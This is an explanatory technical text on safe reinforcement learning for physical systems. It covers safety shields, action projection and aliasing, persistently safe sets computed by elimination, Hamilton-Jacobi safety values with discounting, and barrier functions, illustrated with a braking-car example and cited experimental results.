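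In the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often left the agent with few allowed actions at the next step, so a few bad proposals in a row could trap it. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable set of constraints. In both tasks, though, the agent has to settle at a resting point inside the safe set, which probably favours methods that move it away from the edge. Projection may do better if the best route runs close to an obstacle.

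Both kinds of replacement ignore which allowed action is best for the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there if a safeguard intervenes only at the last moment.

One safeguard checks whether the agent's preferred actions remain safe for the next $N$ steps. If they don't, it simulates many moves near the current state, replacing unsafe actions, and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's action values. The agent then chooses an action using those values, and the safeguard checks that action too. In grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route. The method needs a model that predicts rewards as well as danger.

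### What a safeguard does to learning

Safeguards change the experience an agent learns from, which can speed up learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car that learned faster and earned higher rewards with a safeguard. At first, the safeguard made large corrections, and some episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later, the policy proposed actions that needed fewer corrections. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, a spaceship learned the evasive manoeuvres that their safety layer had initially imposed on it.

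*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safeguard need not limit how good the final policy can be. Its safeguard changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the persistently safe set, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid danger forever. The paper treats the safeguard as part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem in which every action is safe.

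The safeguard leaves safe actions alone, so every safe policy is still available and earns the same return as before. The actions the agent actually takes always form a safe policy, whatever it proposes. The best return with the safeguard therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. In simulated tests, agents with the safeguard committed no safety violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unprotected agents.

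The theorem requires every episode to start in the persistently safe set, and it assumes a perfect safeguard exists. A more cautious safeguard forbids some safe actions, and the agent might need one of them to get the best return. The theorem also covers what the agent can eventually achieve but doesn't cover how quickly it learns.

The safeguard must also stay on after training. Suppose the safeguard sends the robot up whenever it is in cell (2, 1) and proposes moving right, into the pit. Proposing right then leads to the same next cell and the same reward as proposing up, so the robot has no reason to prefer up. If it learns to propose right and someone removes the safeguard, it drives into the pit.

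A safety layer can change different proposed actions into the same action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the worked example of the safety layer, (1, 0) and (0.76, −0.05) both become about (0.52, −0.10). The agent gets the same result from both proposals, even though the second is closer to being safe.

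The effect on learning depends on where the designer puts the safeguard. If it is part of the environment, the agent learns the value of its proposals, and all proposals that lead to the same corrected action have the same value. If it is part of the policy, the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected action. When one constraint is active in the safety layer, the derivative is

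$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \hat{a}} = I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero. The algorithm therefore gets no signal in the one direction that would lead straight back to the allowed actions.

Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the safeguard in the environment with putting it inside the policy, using a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. They proved that the two produce identical updates for a standard algorithm with random actions. With a deterministic policy, putting the safeguard in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the safeguard inside the policy failed to converge. One reason may be that the environment version relies on a learned value function, and small errors in it can create a slope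 where the true value is flat.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the safeguard intervenes, for example

$$w\,\|\hat{a} - a^*\|^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. The agent then has a reason to prefer (0.76, −0.05) to (1, 0). This penalty is less risky than the one in reward shaping, because the safeguard still blocks forbidden actions if $w$ is badly chosen. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, even a constant penalty raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions.

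For a safeguard inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues instead added terms to the learning objective that pull proposed actions towards the allowed set. On all four tasks, the policy version with the best of these terms matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

A penalty can also push the agent too far from the boundary. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes close to obstacles, and every remedy Markgraf and colleagues tried slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm with random actions. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward. The policy learns from the results of its corrected actions, while a separate part of the system learns the safeguard. *FAITH* includes its own proof that nothing is lost if the safeguard is perfect, but a learned safeguard will only approximate a perfect one.

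The agent can learn from either the action it proposed or the one it took, which produced the reward. Krasowski and colleagues found that learning from the action taken helped with projection but hurt with random replacement. They suggest that the policy would have been less likely to choose a random replacement, which is a problem for algorithms that assume all their data come from the current policy.

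Fallback controllers cause an extreme form of aliasing. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that once a fallback takes over, the action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. The paper instead proposes a gradual transition, in which the policy shifts towards safe behaviour and explores less as the safety margin shrinks.

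### When no action passes

All of these methods need at least one allowed action. If there is none, the masked policy divides by zero, resampling never ends and the projection problem has no solution.

The closed-form safety layer always returns an action, but the machine may be unable to carry it out. Suppose each component of the action in the worked example must lie between −1 and 1. The agent can then lower the reading by at most 0.12 in one step, so if the reading is 1.05, no available action can bring it down to 0.90 in that step. For the proposal (1, 0), the formula returns about (−1.40, −0.48), which requires more thrust than the engine can produce.

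Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors alone could leave the projection problem without a solution, and they recommend a fallback controller for that case. Some methods plan a sequence of actions that ends in a region where the agent can stay safe. If the next calculation fails, the agent continues with the previous plan.

If every action really leads into the danger set, no correction can satisfy the next-state condition. The agent can still take the action that goes least far into danger, or hand control to an emergency system outside the model. To keep the guarantee, it has to avoid such states, but checking only the next state does not ensure this. For example, when the gas turbine has fuel at 0.6 and humming at 6.5, the condition allows the agent to keep the fuel level unchanged, but all three actions are fatal in the state that follows.

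## Can a state be outside the danger set and still be lost?

At the end of the last example, the gas turbine was outside its danger set, but every action available to the agent was fatal. The same thing can happen to a car approaching a wall, and the arithmetic is easier to follow.

Let $x$ be the car's distance from the wall in metres and $v$ its speed in metres per second. Once a second the agent chooses the braking $b$, which is either 0 or 2, and the car moves according to

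$$v' = \max(v - b,\, 0), \qquad x' = x - v'.$$

The danger set $D$ contains every state with $x \le 0$, so the distance to danger is simply $x$.

From $(x, v) = (9, 6)$, full braking takes the car through (5, 4) and (3, 2) to (3, 0), where it stops 3 m short of the wall. But the next-state condition also allows the agent to coast to (3, 6), because that state is outside $D$. From there, the next second takes the car to (−1, 4) if it brakes or (−3, 6) if it coasts, so it hits the wall either way.

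From (5, 6), the agent can't avoid the crash even if it brakes at once. Coasting fails the test, while braking passes because it leads to (1, 4). From there, the agent crashes whether it brakes, reaching (−1, 2), or coasts, reaching (−3, 4).

At an even speed $v$, a car that brakes fully still covers

$$(v - 2) + (v - 4) + \ldots + 2 = \frac{v(v-2)}{4}$$

metres before it stops. No other choice of braking covers less ground, because full braking gives the lowest possible speed in every later second. Every state with $x \le v(v-2)/4$ is therefore either in $D$ already or lost. At 6 m/s the braking distance is 6 m, so a car at (9, 6) has 3 m to spare and a car at (5, 6) is 1 m too close.

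These figures depend on the assumption that the car drops to its new speed at the start of each second. A car that slows down smoothly by 2 m/s every second needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, or 9 m from 6 m/s, so it would just touch the wall from (9, 6). An engineer who used the one-second model for that car would count some lost states as safe.

### Inevitably unsafe and persistently safe states

A state outside $D$ is inevitably unsafe if every sequence of actions from it leads into $D$. It is persistently safe if some policy can keep the agent out of $D$ forever from there. The safeguard of Oh and colleagues keeps the agent within the set of persistently safe states. With deterministic transitions, every state is in $D$, inevitably unsafe or persistently safe. The designer chooses only $D$, and the transition function determines which of the other states are persistently safe.

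Researchers have many names for these sets. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. It calls a state safe if it is outside $D$, and viable if the agent can also stay outside $D$ from then on. A robot that is falling and can't recover, but hasn't yet hit the ground, is in a safe state but not a viable one. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls such states irrecoverable and describes them as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of viable states the largest feasible set.

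Some systems have no inevitably unsafe states. On the pit grid, the robot can always move away from the pit or push against the outer wall and stay where it is. Momentum can create such states. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle shows that for a simple moving mass the lost region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. At low speeds the region is hardly larger than the obstacle.

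Lost states can also be far from any danger. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may be unable to avoid a crash, even if the nearest rock is still far ahead. Every state inside the cave is then lost, and so is every state outside from which the plane can't avoid flying in. A larger margin around the rock would not help much, because it would have to be as large as the cave.

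### Finding the set by elimination

The persistently safe set can be computed by starting with everything outside $D$ and repeatedly removing states that have no good action left:

$$K_0 = D^c, \qquad K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : f(s, a) \in K_n \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

For the car, $K_0$ contains every state with $x > 0$. In the first round, a state stays in the set if some action leaves the car short of the wall one second later. Braking is always the better choice, so the test is $x > v - 2$ for speeds of 2 m/s or more. This removes (3, 6) and (1, 4).

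In the second round, the next state must have survived the first. Braking from $(x, v)$ leads to $(x - v + 2,\; v - 2)$. For speeds of 4 m/s or more, that state is in $K_1$ if $x - v + 2 > v - 4$, which simplifies to $x > 2v - 6$. At $v = 6$, $x$ must exceed 6, so this round removes (5, 6) and keeps (9, 6).

| Speed | Removed by $D$ | Removed after round 1 | Removed after round 2 | Removed in the end |
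|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 0$ |
| 4 m/s | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 2$ | $x \le 2$ | $x \le 2$ |
| 6 m/s | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 4$ | $x \le 6$ | $x \le 6$ |
| 8 m/s | $x \le 0$ | $x \le 6$ | $x \le 10$ | $x \le 12$ |

If the car's top speed is 6 m/s, a third round removes nothing, so the computation is finished. At 8 m/s, it takes three rounds to reach the full braking distance.

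*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state $k$-irrecoverable if the agent is certain to enter $D$ within $k$ steps whatever it does. Round $k$ removes the states that are $k$-irrecoverable but not $(k-1)$-irrecoverable, so (1, 4) is removed in the first round and (5, 6) in the second.

### Why one step is then enough

Let $K$ be the set of states that survive every round, and let $D^*$ be the set of all other states. If the agent starts in $K$, has a finite number of actions to choose from, and applies the next-state condition to $D^*$ instead of $D$, then it always has an allowed action and never enters $D$.

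An agent in $K$ always has an allowed action. Take any state $s$ in $K$. For every $n$, the state $s$ was not removed in round $n + 1$, so some action leads from $s$ into $K_n$. This action may depend on $n$, but there are only finitely many actions, so at least one of them leads from $s$ into $K_n$ for infinitely many $n$. Each $K_n$ contains all the later ones, so that action leads into every $K_n$, and therefore into $K$.

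Every allowed action leads from $K$ into $K$, so the agent stays in $K$ by the same induction as before. No state in $K$ is in $D$, so the agent never enters $D$.

Every safe policy remains available, as with the safeguard of Oh and colleagues. Round $n$ removes a state only if the agent will enter $D$ within $n$ steps whatever it does from there, so no safe policy visits a removed state.

For the car, $D^*$ contains the states with $x \le v(v-2)/4$. At (9, 6) the agent now has to brake, because coasting leads to (3, 6), which is in $D^*$. At (13, 6) it may still coast, because coasting leads to (7, 6), which leaves it a metre more than it needs. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the same rule when it collects the state-action pairs that lead into the persistently safe set, and notes that engineers rarely know this set accurately.

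An agent can also search forward from its present state without storing $K$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) requires the engineer to specify only the unsafe states, and assumes that a violation follows any lost state within some fixed number of steps $H^*$. For the car with a top speed of 6 m/s, $H^* = 2$, so the agent has to check its next move and the two after it. At (11, 6), for example, it could coast to (5, 6) and brake to (1, 4) without entering $D$, but its third move would then enter $D$ whatever it did. At a top speed of 30 m/s, $H^*$ rises to 14.

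### An old problem in control theory

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied this recursion for systems that must stay in a given region whatever an unknown disturbance does. He proved that a controller can hold the state in a region from every starting point in it exactly when one round of elimination removes nothing. Control theorists now call such a region a controlled invariant set. He also showed that if a controller whose rule changes over time can do this, so can one that uses only the current state, which means a policy needs no other information.

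Viability theory, a branch of mathematics dating from 1976, studies the same question for systems that must stay within constraints. Its term for the persistently safe set is the viability kernel. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* defined the lost states directly, accounting for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. If an obstacle moves, its position and velocity must be part of the state, and even a parked robot can be lost.

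Bertsekas also found a case where the elimination fails to remove a lost state. Suppose the agent first picks any whole number $n$ and then must walk down a corridor that ends in a pit after $n$ steps. It can survive any given number of steps by picking a large enough $n$, so no round removes its starting state. But whichever number it picks, it eventually falls in. The proof above excludes this case by requiring a finite number of actions.

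For continuous actions, Bertsekas needed other conditions. For example, it is enough for the transition function to be continuous and for the sets of permitted states and actions to be bounded and contain their boundaries. The strict requirement $d(s) > 0$ excludes the boundary of the set of permitted states. If $d$ is continuous, requiring a margin, $d(s) \ge m$, gives a set that contains its boundary, which is another reason to use a margin.

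### When no policy can meet the requirement

A policy that satisfies the original constraint exists only if the agent starts inside a persistently safe subset of the complement of $D$. An engineer can define $D$ clearly without meeting this condition.

Suppose the engineer also counts standing still as a danger for the braking car, because traffic behind might hit it. The car can avoid either danger alone, by braking in time or by never stopping. But a car that never stops covers at least 2 m every second and eventually reaches the wall, so it can't avoid both dangers, and the persistently safe set is now empty.

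Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, 2025) developed a way to find why a requirement is impossible to meet. A shield is a safeguard that software builds automatically from logical rules, and the rules are unrealizable if the environment can always force a violation. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the agent chooses a whole number $y$. One rule requires $y > 1$ at the next step whenever $x < 2$. The other requires $y < x$ whenever $x \ge 2$.

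If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent needs a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2 at the second step, and none exists. This short list of moves explains why the state is lost, and an engineer can read it without studying the agent's policy or a full strategy for the environment.

To find it, the software copies the rules for $k$ steps and uses a solver to check whether some fixed list of environment moves breaks them however the agent responds. With $k = 1$ the solver finds nothing, and with $k = 2$ it finds the list above. Any such list proves that no shield exists. However, the environment may be able to force a violation only by reacting to the agent, which no fixed list can capture. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also search for explanations in which the environment reacts, and this second search finds every violation that the environment can force within $k$ steps.

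The search can still miss a violation that takes more steps than it covers. If the car that must not stop starts 1,000 m from the wall at 2 m/s, it can keep going for 500 seconds, so a search of 100 steps would find no problem. From 1 m away, a single step is enough, because braking stops the car and coasting takes it into the wall. Running the search from states close to danger, as well as from the intended start, therefore makes sense. The example also violates the assumption behind a fixed look-ahead, because no single $H^*$ covers every starting distance.

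Once the engineer knows the cause, they can repair the requirement in several ways. If two rules conflict, the engineer has to relax one of them, for instance by letting the car stop when there is a wall ahead. If the machine is too weak, better equipment enlarges the persistently safe set. With a braking strength of 4, the car at (5, 6) would slow to 2 m/s, reach (3, 2) and then stop. Limiting the starting speed would also work, because a car at (5, 4) is safe even with the old brakes.

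Sometimes the safety requirement is too strict to guarantee. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* considers a robot that sees only part of its surroundings while other things move around it. Nobody can guarantee in general that such a robot will never be in a collision, since something may run into it. The paper uses a weaker guarantee, "passive motion safety", under which the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The danger set then contains only collisions in which the robot is still moving, and a robot with good brakes can avoid these.

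If the agent starts in a state that is already lost, Yu and colleagues ignore the reward and train the policy to make the worst violation as small as possible. How well this works depends on how violation is measured. From (5, 6), a car that brakes throughout first enters $D$ at (−1, 2), and a car that coasts enters it at (−1, 6). The distance $x$ is the same in both cases, although hitting a wall at 6 m/s is far worse than at 2 m/s.

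### The cost of computing the set

For the braking car, a grid with 300 distances and the 16 even speeds from 0 to 30 m/s has 4,800 states. With two actions, each round of elimination takes 9,600 predictions, and 15 rounds are enough to finish and confirm that nothing changes any more. A laptop can make all 144,000 predictions in well under a second.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A drone needs about twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. With 100 grid points per variable there are $10^{24}$ states, and a computer that checks a billion states a second would need about 32 million years for one round with a single action. With 10 points per variable, one round would take about 17 minutes per action, and storing one bit per state would take 125 gigabytes, but 10 points are far too few to describe where a drone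 is in a room.

The software can avoid repeating the whole check in every round by counting how many good actions each state has left. When it removes a state, it updates only the states that lead there. Each state-action pair then needs only one prediction, but the number of states stays the same.

A grid can also introduce rounding errors. The car always lands exactly on a grid point, but most machines land between points, and rounding to the nearest one can make a lost state look safe. To be cautious, the designer can treat each grid point as a small cell and keep the cell only if one action takes every state in it into cells that have not been removed.

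LaValle writes that a common family of sampling-based motion planners doesn't compute the lost region because it is too complicated. Special structure can make the problem easier. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) gives two methods for systems with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. Both approximate the set of states from which a controller can always keep the system within its constraints. One computes a slightly larger set and tolerates an arbitrarily small violation of the constraints, and the other computes a set that lies inside the true one.

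The inner set is the right choice for a strict guarantee, but it must pass the elimination test itself, because not every subset of the persistently safe set will work. If a designer removed every state in which the car stands still from the car's persistently safe set, the remaining states would all be persistently safe, but the car could not stay among them indefinitely.

If the designer already knows which policy is safest, elimination is unnecessary. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* uses almost the same braking car and finds the boundary by simulating full braking from a dense grid of starting states. It then compares its own method with four existing learning algorithms, testing the policies from 15 starting states. Three of the four algorithms produced a policy that broke the stopping condition from at least one of those states. The fourth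 always stopped in time, but its cost was on average 39% above the optimum, compared with about 1% for the paper's method.

Few machines have a safest policy as obvious as full braking. When a machine has too many state variables to compute the persistently safe set on a grid, researchers usually approximate the set with a learned value function.

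## How can the distance be made to look ahead?

The braking car at (3, 6) is certain to crash, but it has the same distance to danger as a car parked at (3, 0). The safety value $V(s)$ is more useful than the current distance. It is the smallest distance to danger that the agent will reach from now on if it acts as safely as possible.

### The safety value

The smallest distance along a trajectory is either the present distance or the smallest distance from the next state onwards. The agent can't change the present distance, so the safest action is the one that makes the rest as large as possible:

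$$V(s) = \min\left\{ d(s),\; \max_a V(f(s, a)) \right\}.$$

For the car, the safest policy is full braking. From (9, 6) it produces the distances 9, 5, 3 and 3, so the safety value is 3. From (5, 6) it produces 5, 1 and −1, where the car would come to rest if the wall were not there, so the safety value is −1. At any even speed,

$$V(x, v) = x - \frac{v(v-2)}{4},$$

which is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. A positive value is the number of metres to spare, and a negative value is the number of metres missing.

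The agent can now apply the next-state condition to $V$ instead of $d$, and require $V(f(s, a)) > 0$. At (9, 6), coasting leads to (3, 6), where $V = -3$, so it fails. Braking leads to (5, 4), where $V = 3$, so it passes. The agent still checks only the next state, but the value of $V$ there already accounts for the states that follow.

An agent that starts with $V > 0$ and obeys this condition always has an allowed action. The equation implies $\max_a V(f(s, a)) \ge V(s)$, so if $V(s)$ is positive, at least one action leads to a state with a positive value. It also implies $d(s) \ge V(s)$, so every state with a positive value is outside $D$. The states with $V > 0$ are the persistently safe set, except for states from which the agent can avoid $D$ only by getting arbitrarily close to it, for example by halving its distance at every step. These states are persistently safe, but their value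 is zero because the distance has no positive lower bound.

Software can compute $V$ by starting with $V_0 = d$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. For the state (5, 6) this gives 5, then 1, then −1, so the value turns negative in the second round, the same round in which the elimination procedure removed the state. Control theorists call the continuous-time version of this method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

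Computing $V$ on a grid, like elimination, becomes impractical with many variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous state variables. A neural network can approximate $V$ without a grid. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*.

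### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning usually finds a value function by starting from a guess and repeatedly updating it with an equation like the one above. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that convergence to a unique solution depends on the update being a contraction, meaning that each update multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount factor $\gamma$ makes the update a contraction.

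The safety equation has no such factor. For the car parked at (3, 0), every action leaves the state unchanged, so the equation reads

$$V(3, 0) = \min\{3,\; V(3, 0)\}.$$

The right answer is 3, but every smaller number is also a solution. If a network's initial estimate for this state is −100, no update will ever correct it. Starting from $V_0 = d$ avoids the problem because $d$ is never too low, but a network's errors during training can still push its estimate below the true value.

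Fisac and colleagues made reinforcement learning applicable by adding a discount:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1 - \gamma)\, d(s) + \gamma \min\left\{ d(s),\; \max_a V_\gamma(f(s, a)) \right\}.$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1 - \gamma$ it ends at once, and only the present distance counts. Taking a minimum or a maximum can't widen the gap between two guesses, so multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. The only solution for the parked car is now 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the guess of −100 starts 103 too low, and 50 updates reduce the error to about 0.5.

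The price is that the discounted value is too optimistic, because an episode that ends just before a crash counts as safe. If we put the exact $V$ into the right-hand side, the result is $(1 - \gamma)\,d(s) + \gamma V(s)$, which is at least $V(s)$ because $d(s) \ge V(s)$. Further updates can only raise it, so $V_\gamma$ is never below $V$. For the lost state (5, 6), the size of the error depends on $\gamma$:

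| Discount factor | Discounted safety value at (5, 6) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | −0.92 |
| Exact value | −1 |

With $\gamma = 0.8$ the lost state looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is close to the true one, but the method still fails when the crash is further away. For example, a car 41 m from the wall at 14 m/s needs 42 m to stop, so it will hit the wall, yet its discounted value is about +0.11. A common remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which reduces the bias but also weakens the contraction.

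### Discounts that keep the sign right

The direction of the error depends on the task. Hsu and colleagues studied problems in which the agent has to reach a target without entering the danger set. They proved that their discounted version may miss some states from which the agent can succeed, but never includes one from which it must fail. Their equation counts an episode that ends before the agent reaches the target as a failure, so the discount makes states look worse instead of better.

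*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea. Its value is $\beta^k$ if the agent arrives safely in a chosen base set after $k$ steps, and zero if it never does. Suppose the base set contains the states where the car is parked short of the wall. With $\beta = 0.9$, full braking from (9, 6) reaches the base set in three steps and gives a value of 0.729, while full braking from (5, 6) gives zero. Discounting lowers the value of a success but never to zero, so the boundary between success and failure is correct for every $\beta$. However, the value now measures how soon the car stops instead of how many metres it has to spare.

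Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that discounting the smallest distance over time gives values that misrepresent the safe set. They replace the minimum with a sum. When their method is adapted to avoiding danger, the agent receives zero at each moment outside $D$ and a negative amount at each moment inside it, and maximises the discounted total. Discounting can't change the sign of this total, so its maximum is zero where the agent can stay out of $D$ and negative where it can't. Standard learning algorithms can work with such a sum directly.

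The drawback of Solanki and colleagues' method is that every safe state has the value zero, whether the car has 3 m to spare or 300 m. A learned approximation will be slightly off zero, and an agent can't distinguish a small error from a small negative value that signals a distant crash. Fisac and colleagues' equation keeps a margin, but its boundary is biased, while Solanki and colleagues' boundary is exact in theory.

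### Barrier functions

Under the condition $V(f(s, a)) > 0$, the car may coast until the last moment and then has to brake as hard as it can. A barrier function makes the approach more gradual. It is a function $h$ that is zero or negative in $D$, and the agent may take only actions for which

$$h(f(s, a)) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(s),$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $\eta = 0.5$, then $h$ can lose at most half its value in one step. After $t$ steps it is still at least $(1 - \eta)^t\, h(s_0)$, so if it starts positive, it stays positive.

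This works only if every state with a positive $h$ has an action that meets the condition. The plain distance doesn't satisfy this requirement when speed matters. Suppose $h = x$, $\eta = 0.5$, and the car is 30 m from the wall, approaching at 10 m/s. Its braking distance is 20 m, so it has 10 m to spare. Coasting takes it to 20 m from the wall, which the condition allows because 20 ≥ 15.

The car can no longer avoid $D$, since it needs all 20 m to stop and $D$ includes $x = 0$. Full braking passes the next two checks (12 ≥ 10 and 6 ≥ 6) but fails the third (2 < 3). Coasting would be worse, so no action passes the third check. The condition allowed the action that made entering $D$ unavoidable, and no check failed until three steps later.

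A constraint on the plain distance can also reject a car that is able to stop. A car that starts 21 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully is 13 m, 7 m and then 3 m away after the first three steps. The constraint requires at least 10.5 m, 6.5 m and 3.5 m, so a safety layer would find no solution at the third step, even though the car would stop 1 m short of the wall.

The safety value solves both problems. The safest action never lowers $V$, so it meets the barrier condition for every $\eta$. For the car, braking leaves $V$ unchanged and coasting lowers it by $v$. At 10 m/s, the condition $V(f(s, a)) > 0$ allows the car to coast when the wall is more than 30 m away. With $V$ as the barrier function and $\eta = 0.5$, the wall must be at least 40 m away for the car to coast, so the car brakes earlier. A smaller $\eta$ makes it brake earlier still.

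### Safety indices

If $V$ is too hard to compute, a designer can write a formula for $h$ by hand. The safety index introduced earlier combines the gap with the speed at which it closes. A simple version for the car, with a minimum gap of 1 m, is

$$h(x, v) = x - 1 - kv.$$

While the car is moving, one second of full braking changes this index by $2k + 2 - v$, so the index doesn't fall as long as the speed is at most $2k + 2$. For a top speed of 10 m/s, $k = 4$ is enough. The designer can calculate the weight $k$ from the strength of the brakes.

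The simple formula makes the car keep a larger gap than necessary. At 10 m/s it requires 41 m, although anything above 20 m would be enough. At 2 m/s it requires 9 m, although the car can stop immediately.

The implicit safe set algorithm, a safeguard that looks for safe actions by querying a simulator, combines a safety index with a slightly different condition. In the sign convention used here, it is

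$$h(f(s, a)) \ge \min\{h(s) + \kappa,\; 0\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. As long as $h$ isn't negative, the agent can move freely provided that $h$ doesn't become negative in the next state. If something has pushed $h$ below zero, the agent must raise it by at least $\kappa$ per step until it is back at zero.

The barrier condition also moves negative values back toward zero, but more and more slowly. Starting at −8 with $\eta = 0.5$, it requires only −4, −2, −1 and so on, which never reaches zero. From the same start with $\kappa = 2$, the safety-index condition requires the agent to be back at zero after four steps. In both cases, the agent can recover only if it has a strong enough action.

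### Learned safety values

In the 2022 work on reachability constraints mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues brought the safety value into constrained policy learning. Their policy maximises reward subject to a limit on its learned safety value, and a multiplier sets how strongly that limit counts in each state. Iterative reachability estimation, from 2023, also learns which states allow the agent to stay safe. In those states the policy pursues reward while staying safe, and elsewhere it tries to return to them while violating the constraint as little as possible.

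According to *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), all earlier learning methods of this kind updated the value of a state from the next state. Information about a fall then travels back only one step per update. If a robot stumbles 50 steps before it hits the ground, the network needs many accurate updates to connect the two events.

Chen and colleagues instead draw a random number of steps $n$ and use the smallest distance the robot actually met during those steps. With distance to danger in place of their unsafety signal, the learning target is

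$$\min\left\{ d(s_t),\; d(s_{t+1}),\; \ldots,\; d(s_{t+n-1}),\; b \right\}.$$

The last entry $b$, the network's own estimate for the state $s_{t+n}$, is included with probability $\delta^n$. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the average number of steps to $1/(1 - \lambda)$, which is 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$.

The update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, because it does not always rely on the network's estimate. If both parameters are 0.99, each update roughly halves the difference between two guesses, while a one-step update with $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks it by only 1%. The learned value is still too optimistic, because a target that stops after $n$ steps can miss a later fall. This error disappears as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

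The method was tested on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 37 degrees of freedom. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles. In tests on the real robot, people pushed it and threw balls at it. The table compares the method with the one-step discounted equation. The warning time is the share of the period before a violation during which the learned value already predicted the violation. A missed state is one that the network rated safe but that led to a violation.

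| Task | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Missed states, one-step | Missed states, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

Looking further ahead made a large difference. In simulation, setting $\lambda = 0$, which reduces the method to single steps, made it do about as badly as the discounted equation. But on the real robot, the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the states that led to a violation. On real flat ground, $\lambda = 0.5$ did slightly better than 0.99. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make distant predictions less reliable.

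These values also describe one fixed walking policy. A negative value means that this policy will fail, but another policy might recover. The values are useful for a monitor that gives a warning or triggers a recovery controller, but such a monitor will sometimes intervene in states where failure can still be avoided.

### From a learned value to a policy

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, used a learned safety value to train a driving policy. The task is to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road and return to the lane. The car can fail by hitting the obstacle or by skidding, so they used a smooth version of the minimum to combine the distance to a collision and the distance to instability.

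Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car. These manoeuvres, together with some artificial variations, gave about 4.4 million transitions. A network learned the discounted safety value from these transitions, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Taking the maximum over actions is risky when learning from recorded data, because the network may assign a high value to an action that no driver tried. Jiang and colleagues instead fitted a weighted average of the recorded actions' values, giving safer actions four times the weight of the others. In their learned boundary, the unsafe region in front of the obstacle gets longer when the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, as it should.

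They then trained one policy in simulation with a cost that rises from 0 to 1 as the safety value falls below zero, and another with the same kind of cost based on the present distance. Over ten random seeds, neither policy hit the obstacle. The policy trained with the safety value completed the whole manoeuvre in every run, while the other did so in 70% of runs. In this test, looking ahead did not prevent additional collisions, but it helped the car recover after avoiding the obstacle, without leaving the road or turning too far.

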